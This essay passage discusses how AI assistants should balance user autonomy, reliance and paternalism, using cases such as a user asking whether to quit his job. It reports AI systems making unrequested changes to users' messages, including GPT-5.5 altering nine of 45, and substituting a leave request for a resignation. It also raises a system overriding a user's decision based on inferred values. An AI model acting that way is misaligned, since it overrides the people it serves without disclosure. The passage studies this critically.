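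Imran mostly brings up work on bad days, so the system has much less information about his job than he thinks. Of the roughly 130 working days in six months, he has mentioned about 14. If the other 116 were tolerable, he had no reason to mention them. The system could tell him to resign because he has been unhappy for months, which would give him the verdict he asked for and spare him a hard decision, but it would be judging the job from those 14 days.

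The system could instead refuse, saying it can't make such a decision for him. This avoids a bad verdict but withholds useful information. He once told it that his savings would last four months and that his last job search took six. If it doesn't remind him, he might resign tomorrow and run out of money two months before he finds work.

The system could also give a view and return the decision to him:

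"I'd stay until you have another offer. Your savings would last four months, and your last search took six. But I mostly hear about this job on bad days, so what is it like the rest of the time? Your sister has seen you change jobs before and may know better than I do. It's up to you, and I'll help whichever you choose."

This reply gives Imran a reason he can check and explains why the system might be wrong. It also sends him to someone who knows him outside the conversation, which keeps one of his alternatives to the system in use.

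The reply goes further than OpenAI's example of a similar case. When a user asks whether to break up with a partner, the Model Spec rules out answering yes. The approved reply says that only the user can decide and asks when the feelings began to change, without offering a view. That approach suits a question about feelings better than one that depends partly on savings.

Suppose Imran next says his manager is trying to force him out, and asks the system to agree. The changed shifts fit that explanation, but they also fit a staff shortage, and the system should keep saying so until he brings better evidence. Suppose he then decides to resign and asks for a letter. The system can mention his savings once more, outside the letter, but the letter must say that he is resigning. Writing a request for unpaid leave instead would be the kind of substitution that Yang found. Yang recommends that an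 assistant disclose, outside the document, any important departure from the user's decision and get explicit approval for it.

The system's view can influence a decision even when the system leaves that decision to the user. Imran may give the system's opinion more weight than his sister's just because he hears it first. In Yang's experiment, fewer people went through with their decision when the assistant merely asked whether they wanted its view. To find out which of the three replies is best, researchers would have to ask people like Imran months later how they felt about what they had done.

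### The dispute over paternalism

Imran might object that he asked for a decision and got a question about his weekdays and a suggestion to call his sister. He is an adult, and the system sees only a small part of his life. Signs of reliance are also poor evidence of harm, as Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts showed. A provider that trains its system to discourage reliance anyway applies its own idea of a good life to millions of people. Repeated advice to talk to friends may be both useless and hurtful to someone whose friends really have let him down. OpenAI makes as many of its rules as possible easy to override, partly to avoid this kind of paternalism.

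On the other hand, a request shows only what someone wants at that moment. In Sharma and colleagues' data, some people who regretted sending a message Claude had written had received exactly what they asked for. Compliance can also shape later requests. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* argues that the danger of flattery is that it changes the user. If six months of agreement have taught Imran to expect agreement, giving him more of it respects his autonomy less than it seems to.

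Under Anthropic's test, the user's own considered judgement is meant to settle the matter. But the system usually has to guess what that judgement would be, and the guess can lead directly to lock-in. For example, a system could withhold Imran's resignation letter on the grounds that he has always valued security and would regret leaving, and so overrule him in the name of his own values.

The safest way to learn what a user would endorse is to ask, preferably before the user is tempted. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to supply complete code, because the programmer wanted to learn. The programmer had stated the rule, so the assistant did not have to infer it. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

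But people are entitled to change their minds about such rules. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so on a strict reading the assistant should have given the programmer the code. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to remind the user of the rule once and then follow the latest instruction. A user who wants a firmer commitment could specify that the rule can be dropped only after a day's delay.

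A system can carry out an instruction while disagreeing with it, so the two sides of the dispute conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.5 came close to doing this in Yang's first scenario. It wrote all 45 messages, and each time the executive then asked for its opinion, it gave one based on the earlier conversation. But it made unrequested changes to nine of the messages, so it didn't fully separate its opinion from its work. Stronger steering needs a special reason, such as acute danger or a user who is a child.

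### What should stay fixed and what should adapt

A system that never adapted to Ruth would waste her time by explaining double-entry bookkeeping every week. The table shows which parts of the system's behavior a longer relationship justifies changing and which it doesn't.

| Should stay fixed | Should adapt to the user |
|---|---|
| Its view of the facts, until new evidence arrives | How much it explains, and in what words |
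| Carrying out the user's decision, or openly saying that it hasn't | What it assumes about her plans, until she says otherwise |
| Telling her that it is an AI when she sincerely asks | Its tone and format |
| Support for her contact with other people | Which skills it helps her practise and which tasks it takes over |
| Its limits on dangerous requests | How often it offers an opinion she didn't ask for |

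In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's fixed rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another character.

Ruth can check the first row. She could ask the system about next year's takings in a new conversation, with its memory switched off and the same figures attached. If the answer is 4 percent there and 12 percent in the old conversation, she can ask which fact explains the difference. The theatre contract would be a good reason, but if the system can name only her confidence, the forecast has drifted. A provider could run the same comparison on thousands of test questions before releasing a model.

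Warmth is harder to classify. People want different amounts of it, which is a reason to adapt, but the warmer chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial left people sadder when conversations ended. The Model Spec lets tone follow a user's history but bars the model from initiating undue familiarity, and the boundary between the two isn't sharp. A stricter rule would be easier to apply. The system would become warmer whenever Ruth asked, but not just because she had used it for a year.
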